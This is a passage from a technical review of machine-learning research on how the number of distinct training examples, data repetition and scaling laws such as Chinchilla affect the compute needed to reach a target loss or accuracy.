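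These increases compound, so going from 30% of the table to 25% multiplies the steps by between 1.4⁵ and 1.5⁵, or roughly five to eight. The batch size was 512 throughout this range and the network stayed the same, so compute rises by the same factor. Increasing the number of distinct examples by 20%, from 3,600 to 4,320, therefore cuts compute by more than 80%, which is close to the saving that Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro found for linear classifiers near the minimum.

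The saving cannot continue at this rate. Extra examples shorten the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing, but the network still has to fit the training set, which took 1,000 to 10,000 steps. In most runs that trained on larger shares of a table, accuracy on new entries rose at almost the same time as training accuracy, so little delay was left to remove. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within 100,000 steps even when it trained on 95% of the table.

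The minimum also depends on the training recipe. Adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the size of the weights. A network with large weights can easily fit its training examples, but it does well on new ones only once its weights have shrunk to a middle range, which may take a long time. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this explanation to remove grokking from arithmetic tasks and produce it on images, text and molecules. Better settings alone might therefore save some of the compute that extra examples seem to save. Power and colleagues did not retune their settings for each training share, so their figures may overstate how much compute the examples themselves save.

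Models other than transformers also learn slowly near a threshold. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, describes grokking even in linear models, where theorists can calculate the delay before generalization from the number of examples and the strength of regularization, such as weight decay. Training becomes very slow near critical points, such as the point where a model can only just fit its data.

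### Image classifiers with reused and fresh data

A table of 14,400 entries with one exact rule is an extreme case. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) ran a cleaner test on images in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, training each network twice with the same settings, batch size and number of steps. One copy trained on a limited set of images many times, and the other trained on fresh images throughout, so D and compute were equal and only U differed.

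The test needs far more images than the standard CIFAR-10 dataset contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated 6 million similar ones with an image model and labeled them with a classifier. They trained one copy of each network for 100 epochs on 50,000 of these images and another for a single pass over 5 million. On a second task, distinguishing hunting dogs from birds in real photographs, they compared 120 epochs on 10,000 images with fewer than 8 epochs on 155,000.

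The two copies improved at almost the same rate until the first had fitted its limited set, which Nakkiran and colleagues defined as reaching a training error below 1%. They measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. Across 500 random network designs, the final soft errors of the two copies were often within 3% of each other, even though the second copy had trained on 100 times as many distinct images.

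Beyond that point, the network with the limited set has almost nothing left to learn from it and stops improving, while the network with fresh images can keep improving. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied the size of the limited set, more images mainly postponed this point. Before it, the curves for different sizes lay close together. So having 5 million images saves little compute if 50,000 can comfortably reach the target error, but a target lower than 50,000 images allow requires the larger set.

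More examples may still save some compute, because the experiment compares error at equal compute, not compute at equal error. Error falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in error can correspond to many steps. For example, if error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, a network at 13% error would need about 1.7 times as many steps to reach 10%. The published comparisons don't rule out savings of that size.

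The result also depends on the measure. The two copies had similar soft error but very different test loss, because repeated training on the same images makes a network overconfident, and loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Researchers usually judge language models by loss, so they cannot assume that repeated text will match fresh text as closely as repeated images matched fresh ones here. Most of the runs also used random crops and flips, which make each repeat of an image slightly different. The gap was larger without these, or with smaller training sets. In a linear regression with 20 examples, fresh data did much better than repeated data.

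### Evidence from 2026

Together, the studies suggest that enlarging the pool saves much compute when the pool is close to the minimum needed for the target, and little when it is well above that minimum. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tests this pattern directly by measuring how many steps small transformers need on datasets of increasing size, with the model and training settings fixed.

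The pattern holds for three-digit multiplication. The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy on new problems fell as the dataset grew, then levelled off. The fall may be steeper than the averages show, because they exclude runs that had not reached the target after 50,000 steps.

The second task was to fill in a table of scores for aligning two short strings of DNA letters. The networks learned fastest from a dataset of intermediate size. Larger datasets took more steps, both to fit the training examples and to get new ones right. Simple rules for updating a row of binary cells gave mixed results. For one rule, the number of steps soon became nearly flat as the dataset grew. For another it rose on large datasets, and a third rule remained hard to learn within the limit at any dataset size. So the number of steps does not necessarily level off on every task when the training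 recipe stays fixed. Liu and colleagues found a similar slowdown on sparse parity.

A fixed number of steps can also make large datasets look worse than they are. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained two kinds of network on parity tasks and found that, with a limit of 10,000 steps, a transformer often failed on large datasets because it had not yet fitted the training examples. Raising the limit in proportion to the dataset did not always fix this. With 22 bits, training accuracy was lower on the largest dataset than on one of 24,000 examples, despite ten times as many steps.

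Because of free disposal, none of these slowdowns raises the minimum compute, although finding the best subset size takes some compute of its own.

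## Why do small, repeated datasets sometimes train faster?

Liu and colleagues call it the small-vs-large gap when repeating a small dataset takes less compute than training on a large one. In most of these experiments, the small dataset is a random sample, so its examples are no better than the others. The experimenters vary the number of distinct examples, U, and compare either the results at equal compute or the number of examples, D, processed before reaching a target.

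### Arithmetic with repeated examples

In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers on three kinds of calculation. In one, the network finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 1 million, and is scored on how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it has learned to recognize. In another, it multiplies two such numbers and gives the remainder after division by 67. All the networks on these two tasks had 35 million parameters, so runs that processed the same number of examples used the same compute.

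| Distinct examples | Divisors learned (1 billion examples processed) | Multiplication accuracy (600 million examples processed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 21 | 1.6% |
| 5 million | about 38 | 3.8% |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited (almost no repeats) | 27 | 3.0% |

The best pool size depended on how long the networks trained. After 30 million examples, the networks with only 1 million or 5 million distinct examples were ahead on divisors. They then began to overfit, meaning their error on new problems rose, and networks with larger pools overtook them.

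On multiplication, accuracy rises in sudden jumps, so the averages hide large differences between runs. Seven of the 25 networks trained on 50 million distinct examples learned the task almost perfectly, but none of the 30 trained on fresh examples did. Longer training did not help the networks with fresh examples, which still failed after 2 billion examples.

The third task was to calculate the eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix, which are numbers that summarize what the matrix does. In earlier work by Charton, networks trained on fresh examples needed eight layers to learn this. With repeated examples, four of 30 four-layer networks learned the task, while none did with fresh ones. A smaller network takes less compute per example, so repetition could save compute here by reducing N as well.

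The main experiments all used one learning rate, so they do not show whether better settings would have rescued the networks with fresh examples.

*Lower Diversity Accelerates Convergence for Regression* (Kotha, 2024) describes a related effect. A transformer had to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. Every batch contained new numbers, but the relationships came from a fixed list. With a list of intermediate length, the transformer learned a general method, which works for any linear relationship, much sooner than with unlimited relationships, but later replaced it with one that suited only the relationships on the list. With 32 relationships it never learned the general method, and with 4,096 the speedup had disappeared.

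### Where a hundredfold saving comes from

Liu and colleagues looked for the gap on four tasks: sparse parity, modular addition, the single-index model, and linear regression from examples in the input, as in Kotha's experiment. In the single-index model, the label is an unknown function of the input's position along one hidden direction. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on all four tasks and simpler two-layer networks on parity and the single-index model, tuning the learning rate separately for each setup. They measured compute as batch size times steps, which is proportional to FLOP for a fixed network.

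Networks learned faster on every task when training started with a small dataset. On every task except parity, this training later moved on to more data, because a network trained only on a small dataset may learn quickly but have a higher final error.

Their largest reported saving comes from parity with 20 bits, six of them hidden. The large dataset contained all 2²⁰ possible inputs, and the small one contained 2¹⁴. Training was full-batch, so every step processed the whole dataset.

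| Distinct examples | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | about 1,500 | about 25 million |
| 1,048,576 | more than 2,000 | more than 2.1 billion |

Liu and colleagues put the saving at about 100-fold, and the rounded figures in the table give at least 85-fold. Most of the saving comes from the smaller batch size. Each step on the small dataset processes 64 times fewer examples, while the number of steps falls only about 1.3-fold. Someone with all the inputs could get much of the 64-fold saving by training on small batches drawn from them. Only the 1.3-fold reduction in steps shows faster learning per step.

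The gap also appeared with small batches of equal size. A step then takes the same compute on either dataset, so these runs are better evidence that repetition itself can save compute. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports a similar result for a transformer on the same kind of parity task. The transformer learned the task from 10,000 examples repeated for 1,000 epochs, but one trained on 1 million examples failed even to fit its training data.

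It is odd that training on the complete dataset is slower, since its gradients have no sampling error. In theory, a network could use these exact gradients to find the hidden bits quickly. Liu and colleagues explain that this would require a learning rate of around 20⁶, or 64 million, which is far too large to use in practice.

### How a small sample speeds up the first layer

In a two-layer network, the first layer turns the input into features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them. To solve parity, the first layer has to pick out the hidden bits, but its updates are proportional to the output weights. Those weights start small, so the first layer changes very little early in training.

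An output weight grows when its feature correlates with the label. Across all possible inputs, this correlation is tiny until the feature begins to reflect the hidden bits. A small sample of U examples adds a larger accidental correlation, of about 1/√U, which pushes the output weight in the same direction at every step. As the output weight grows, the updates to the first layer grow too, and the network learns the hidden bits sooner.

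Liu and colleagues analyze this mathematically for a single neuron and two hidden bits among n. The initial correlation is about 1/n across all inputs and about 1/√U in a small sample of U examples. With n = 100, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 across all inputs and 0.05 in a sample of 400, so the output weight at first grows about five times faster on the sample. The advantage disappears when the sample reaches about n² examples, which is 10,000 here.

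In their theorem, the neuron trains on the small sample first and then on all inputs. The bound on the total number of steps is proportional to (Un)^¼, ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing U from 10,000 to 400 lowers it by a factor of about 2.2. This is an upper bound, and Liu and colleagues think part of it is too high, so the true saving may differ.

If accidental correlations cause the speedup, the labels in the small sample do not need to be correct. To test this, Liu and colleagues first trained networks on a small set with random labels, then switched to the large set with correct ones. On parity and the single-index model, the speedup was about as large as with correct labels throughout. A transformer learning modular addition also benefited, even though a fifth of its training used random labels. Since these labels contain no information about the task, the benefit must come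 from how the early training changes the weights.

### Getting the same speed from a large dataset

The explanation also implies that a developer could speed up training on a large dataset by adjusting the layers directly. Liu and colleagues tried this on 20-bit parity by making the starting weights smaller in the first layer and larger in the others. Some combinations eliminated the gap. Giving the first layer a higher learning rate than the second also greatly reduced the gap.

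The gap in training speed between small, repeated datasets and fresh data was harder to close in transformers. On parity, training on fresh data worked best when the weights that control attention started at eight times their usual size. With 100 epochs on a small dataset, the best starting size was only twice the usual one. Adjusting the starting size narrowed the gap on several tasks but did not always close it. AdamW, which adjusts the size of updates for each parameter separately, removed the gap in the simpler networks. The transformers still showed a gap even though they had used AdamW from the start, so Liu and colleagues regard their explanation as incomplete for transformers.

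Small datasets worked well across a wider range of settings than the large one, which needed careful tuning. Part of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore a saving in tuning. This could still matter in practice, because large models can't be tuned as exhaustively as the tiny networks Liu and colleagues studied, where each map of starting weights took about 42 million training runs.

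The size of the gap in bigger models is hard to predict from these experiments. The gap widened with deeper networks and harder tasks but narrowed with wider networks, and developers usually increase both depth and width.

### Why earlier explanations fall short

Some theorists have attributed the benefit of repetition to what a network can learn from using the same batch twice. With fresh batches, each update depends only on simple correlations between the labels and functions of the input. After one update on a batch, the weights contain information about its labels, so a second update on the same batch can detect more complicated patterns. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that for some single-index targets, which depend on the input only through one hidden direction, two steps on the same large batch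 are enough to find that direction. With fresh batches, the number of steps needed grows without limit as the number of input dimensions increases.

This explanation cannot account for the full-batch experiments, because they reused both the small and the large dataset at every step. It also does not apply to parity or modular addition, where the known lower bounds are the same for both kinds of learning.

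The gap also appears in full-batch training, which has no noise from batch to batch. So it can't arise only because batches from a small dataset resemble one another more closely and make the updates less noisy.

A third explanation is that some bits in a small sample are +1 more often than −1, and earlier theory shows that such imbalances can make parity easier to learn. Liu and colleagues removed the imbalances from their small dataset, and it kept its advantage. Giving fresh examples the same imbalances as a small sample helped much less than repetition, unless the imbalances came from a sample of about 32 examples. The theory predicts a weak effect because the signal depends on all k hidden bits being unbalanced at once. That signal is about 1/√(Uᵏ), or one part in 4 trillion for 16,384 examples and six hidden bits. The accidental correlation that makes the output layer grow is much larger,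 at about one part in 128.

### Teaching language models to reason

Repetition can also help in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a more specialized dataset. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues fine-tuned language models on long worked solutions written by other models (*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Each run in the table below trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, with one solution per update, so the runs used about the same compute. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

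| Distinct solutions | Epochs | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.7% | 22.3% | 11.5% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 42.3% | 39.2% | 34.0% |

Even training on 400 solutions repeated 128 times beat the single pass by 12 to 26 percentage points. Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so this choice did not favor repetition.

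Another of their experiments, on mathematics solutions, measures compute more directly. With 400 solutions and 16 epochs, the model averaged 26.1% on the three tests after 6,400 updates. With 6,400 solutions and four epochs, it averaged 24.1% after 25,600 updates. The smaller set therefore gave a slightly better result with a quarter of the compute. A larger set was still useful when more compute was available, since training on 1,600 solutions for 16 epochs raised the average to 35.5%.

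Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer. After one epoch on the large set, Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller set. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has, but they leave the cause open. The growth of output weights may not explain these results, because it matters most when those weights start near zero, and fine-tuning starts from a trained model.

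The result also depends on the measure of performance. As the number of epochs rose, Olmo3-7B's test scores improved, but its loss on unseen solutions got worse. An equal-performance curve based on loss would therefore make repetition look harmful. Test scores stopped improving once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. Beyond that point, the average score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 29.1% after 8 epochs to 12.4% after 128.

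Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar advantage with a 14-billion-parameter model. Eight epochs on about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one epoch on about 20,000. Eight epochs on the larger set reached 66.0%, but took eight times as much compute.

Ordinary fine-tuning tasks may not benefit in the same way. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) studied four datasets from customers of the AI company Baseten. After about two epochs, loss on unseen examples rose, output quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions.

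Repetition may also do harm that appears only later. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained one copy of a model on 4,480 solutions once each and another on 579 solutions about eight times each. Both then solved about 95% of a set of mathematics problems. After further training on everyday instructions, the first copy still solved 94.8%, but the second solved only 86.0%. A third copy, trained on the same 579 problems with a new solution each time, did not have this weakness. In harsher tests, a few updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Two runs that reach equal accuracy by the end of training may therefore not be equally useful to a developer who plans to train the model further.

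### Starting small with a large pool

None of this contradicts free disposal, because the owner of a large dataset can train on a random subset first and keep the rest for later. That small, repeated datasets sometimes train faster affects how best to use data, but it doesn't make owning more data a disadvantage.

In Charton and Kempe's experiments, networks did best when trained on a mix of repeated and fresh examples. A quarter of the training examples came from a fixed random set of 50,000, and the rest were newly generated. After 600 million examples, these networks had learned 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for networks trained only on fresh examples. Networks trained on a single pool of 25 million examples had learned 62 after 1 billion examples. Choosing which examples to repeat worked little or no better than picking them at random, so the benefit did not come from better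 data.

Finding a good schedule does not have to take much compute. On parity, Liu and colleagues tested an automatic rule that moved to a larger subset when training accuracy reached 75%, or after 50 epochs. It worked about as well as their hand-made schedule.

It is unknown whether starting small would save compute in pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text. The studies above used small networks on artificial tasks or fine-tuned existing models. Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the gap directly in much real-world text, because such text already contains many near-duplicates and lacks the clear structure of their tasks. Charton and Kempe likewise believe natural repetition in web text may already provide some of the benefit.

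Pretraining studies have mostly examined repeating a whole dataset, for which *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports diminishing returns after about four epochs. A direct test would be to train two separately tuned copies of a large model to the same loss, one on fresh text throughout and the other on a small repeated subset first.

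## How do language-model scaling laws trade text against compute?

Measuring an equal-performance curve directly for a large language model would take many expensive training runs, so researchers fit a scaling law to several hundred smaller models and calculate the curve from it.

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

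L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.35, doubling the text cuts the text penalty by about 22%, and halving that penalty takes about seven times as much text.

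Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models for less than one epoch, so D equaled U. Strictly speaking, the formula therefore describes the effect of processing more fresh text.

### From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues had distinguished D from U two years earlier. One of their formulas predicted loss from model size and the number of distinct tokens, for models trained until their loss on unseen text stopped improving. Another predicted loss from model size and the number of training steps, with unlimited text. They concluded that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and process only 1.8 times as much text.

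Many developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analyzed the runs in three ways:

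- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so each budget had a clear best size.
- They fitted the formula above to the final losses of all the runs.

The first two methods implied that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. The resulting ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The third method implied that the amount of text should grow somewhat faster than model size.

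"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. This compares only two large models, but the gap is wide, and Chinchilla also did better on most other tests.

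Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and measured losses partway through runs, when the learning rate was still too high for a run ending at that point. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that found other causes, including choices about whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, how long to warm up the learning rate, and how carefully to tune each size of model. All of these matter most for small models, and Kaplan's models were smaller than Hoffmann's.

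### The corrected constants

The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published for the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

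They found two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a 70-billion-parameter model, this gives a compute-optimal amount of about 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what Chinchilla used. The exponents each have a standard error of about 0.02. The constant B is much less certain (2,085 ± 1,293), but it does not affect the ratios below.

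### Deriving the equal-loss curve

To see how text trades against compute, fix the loss L and solve the formula for N:

N = [A / (L − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α)

This is the size of model needed to reach the target with D tokens. Training compute is 6ND, so

C = 6D × [A / (L − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α)

Two things happen as D changes. With very little text, the text penalty alone uses up almost all of the permitted loss, so the model has to be enormous. With a great deal of text, the text penalty nearly vanishes and the model can shrink, but only to a certain size. Beyond that, more text just adds compute. The minimum lies in between, and setting the derivative of C to zero shows where:

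α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the compute-optimal point, a 1% larger model and 1% more text reduce the loss by the same amount. The size penalty makes up a fixed share of the reducible loss, L − E, equal to β/(α + β). With the corrected exponents, that share is 51.3%, and the text penalty makes up the other 48.7%.

Reaching a target loss of 2.514 takes the least compute with 1 billion parameters and 22.7 billion tokens. The size penalty is then 0.357 and the text penalty is 0.340, which add up to the 0.697 that the target permits.

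Now suppose that the developer processes half as much text:

1. The text penalty grows by a factor of 2^0.3658, or 1.29, from 0.340 to 0.438.
2. That leaves 0.697 − 0.438 = 0.259 for the size penalty, which has to fall by a factor of 1.38.
3. The model has to grow by a factor of 1.38^(1/0.3478), or about 2.5.
4. Compute is 2.5 times the parameters multiplied by half the tokens, or about 1.26 times the minimum.

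The same steps give the rest of the curve:

| Text compared with the optimum | Tokens processed | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5.7 billion | 17.2 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 |
| Half | 11.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.26 |
| The same | 22.7 billion | 1 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Twice | 45.4 billion | 570 million | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.15 |
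| Four times | 90.8 billion | 400 million | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 |
| Ten times | 227 billion | 290 million | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 |

With fewer than about 3.2 billion tokens, one seventh of the optimum, the text penalty alone exceeds 0.697, so no model, however large, can reach the target in a single pass.

The last column is the same for every target loss. If x is the amount of text divided by the compute-optimal amount, then

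C / C_min = x × [0.513 / (1 − 0.487 × x^−0.366)]^(1/0.348)

The target loss does not appear, because the 51:49 split at the minimum is the same for all targets. A and B also drop out. They determine the optimal number of tokens, but the factor by which a given departure from that number raises compute depends only on the exponents.

The curve is quite flat near its minimum. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their law that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an increase of 12% at 0.6 times the best size and 19% at 2.2 times, so the two laws give similar increases even though they give different best sizes.

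### What a larger pool of text could save

The table varies D, the number of tokens processed, and compute rises again once D passes the optimum. C*(U) never rises as U grows, because a developer can leave extra text unused (free disposal). If no text is repeated, C*(U) matches the table's compute up to the optimum and stays constant after that.

By this estimate, a developer who goes from half the compute-optimal amount of text to the full amount saves about 20% of the compute, and one who goes from a quarter to the full amount saves about 77%. Text beyond the optimum saves no compute. The true savings are probably smaller, because a developer who is short of text can also train on it more than once, which the Chinchilla law doesn't account for.

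As in the image experiments, whether a pool is large enough depends on the target. At a loss of 2.514, a pool of 100 billion tokens is more than four times the compute-optimal amount. At a loss of 1.976, the formula's optimum is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. Reaching that loss in one pass takes at least about 180 billion tokens, so a pool of 100 billion would be too small however much compute was used.

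Better text would change the constants and so move the whole curve. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a result from the Chinese company DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

### Why developers process more text than the optimum

Developers train many models on far more text than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the usual compute-optimal ratio. This is called overtraining, and developers do it to reduce the compute needed to run the model afterward. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it processes or generates, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it.

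Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this to the calculation. They fixed the loss and minimized

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Total compute is lowest with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. The total falls by 28%, but training compute rises by about 29%, because 13.6 × 2.84 is about 1.29 times 30. The developer uses more compute in training to save a larger amount when the model is in use.

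Overtraining a model can add much more training compute than that. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the corrected formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with 640 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much. This comparison is rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different model design, and their runs used far fewer tokens per parameter than Llama 3 8B's roughly 1,900.

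Newer ways of using models strengthen the case for small ones. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep a correct answer, if there is a way to recognize one. With a fixed compute budget for running the model, a model one tenth the size can make ten times as many attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the scaling law and fitted it to 106 models. They found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on more text, than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Models they then trained this way did better than models that followed Chinchilla's rule and had the same budgets. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the size of the effect for frontier models is uncertain.

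Overtrained models use more text than the amount that minimizes training compute for a given loss. Beyond that amount, more text allows a smaller model to reach the same loss but increases training compute, so these models are not evidence that more text saves training compute.

### How well the formula fits far from the optimum

The formula is least reliable where text is scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70% above those of other models with similar compute. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, fewer than 0.4. In the worked example, the model trained on a quarter of the optimal text has 17.2 billion parameters and 5.7 billion tokens, or 0.33 tokens per parameter. The figure of 4.3 therefore falls in the region where the formula is known to fail, and the high losses there suggest that the compute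 needed is actually greater.

Even if the formula is right, small errors in its exponents matter more when there is less text. Training on a quarter of the text takes 3.6 times the compute if both exponents are one standard error lower, and 5.3 times if both are one standard error higher. With half the text, the figures are 1.24 and 1.28 times.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling as they added text, even at the highest ratios. They concluded that they had no evidence for De Vries's earlier claim that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model's loss. However, loss can keep falling even if such a limit exists. The Chinchilla law itself has a limit at about 15% of the optimal size with the corrected exponents, and it predicts that a smaller model's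 loss keeps falling forever without reaching that of the compute-optimal model.

They also found that the benefit of extra text fades faster than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. Processing four times the optimal amount of text takes about 1.2 times the minimum compute using the exponents from runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, and about 1.4 times using the exponents from all their runs. Overtraining is therefore likely to take more compute than a fit to ordinary runs suggests.

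### Would a different law change the ratios?

The Chinchilla law adds the two penalties together, which implies that extra text benefits a small model as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) examined two large sets of training runs: Farseer, with 404 published runs, and their own SK-Grid, with 134. They found that increasing model size and text together reduced the loss by more than the separate effects would imply. The additive law fitted well in the middle of the range but poorly at the edges, where models had very little or very much text for their size.

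Their alternative raises the sum of the penalties to a power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer web text and SK-Grid. The new law was usually more accurate, especially when predicting larger runs from smaller ones. On the largest SK-Grid runs, which Videau and colleagues kept out of the fit, its average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the additive law.

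The coupling does not directly affect the equal-loss curve. For a fixed loss, one can subtract E and undo the power:

(L − E)^(1/k) = A/N^α + B/D^β

The left side is a constant, so the rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives the same formula for the ratios. But adding k to the fit changes the best-fit values of α and β, which affect the ratios.

*Neural Scaling Universality* keeps the additive law but argues that all current language models share the same exponents. It derives an exponent of one third for training time from the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and applies it to the amount of text when every token is new. It also derives an exponent of one third for model size from the way errors shrink as networks get wider and deeper. On this view, changes to the text or the model design alter only the constants A and B. They would shift the compute-optimal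 amount of text, but training on half that amount would always take the same multiple of the minimum compute. Fits with these exponents match both the Chinchilla and Farseer results well, although the Chinchilla fit leaves out runs with very little text.

The ratios for each set of exponents are:

| Runs and law | α | β | Compute with half the text | With a quarter | With four times | Least usable text |
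|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, corrected additive law | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1/7 |
| Universal exponents | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.23 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1/8 |
| Sardana's runs, additive law | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1/34 |
| Farseer, additive law | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1/14 |
| Farseer, coupled law | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1/8 |
| SK-Grid, additive law | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1/8 |
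| SK-Grid, coupled law | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.0 | Cannot reach | 2.0 | 1/2.7 |

On Farseer, the coupled law gives almost the same ratios as the corrected Chinchilla law. On SK-Grid, it implies that departures from the optimum require much more compute, and that a quarter of the optimal text is not enough with any amount of compute. On both sets of runs, switching from the additive to the coupled law raises the estimate of the extra compute needed when there is too little text. Since the coupled law fits the runs at the edges better, the additive law probably underestimates that extra compute, at least for training without repeated text.

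In all the fits, halving or doubling the text near the optimum changes the required compute by a factor of two at most, and usually by much less. The fits differ widely for a severe shortage of text. With a quarter of the optimal text, one published set of exponents gives 1.8 times the compute, while another makes the target impossible to reach.

Researchers also disagree about the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that its result held up. But when Videau and colleagues extrapolated the two laws fitted to Farseer to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times beyond the data, the optimum was about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive law and 20 to 40 under the coupled law. Under the coupled law, the optimal ratio rises with compute on SK-Grid but falls on Farseer.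 The multiples in the table are therefore easier to estimate than the number of tokens they multiply.

### Tuning and the limits of small runs

Some of the disagreement may come from how carefully each group tuned its models. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and tried many combinations of settings at each size. When they used only 4 combinations per size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

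Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore raises the losses of small models most, which could make model size look more valuable than it is and distort α. Videau and colleagues also warn that the choice of settings can change how size and text appear to be coupled and where the optimum appears to be.

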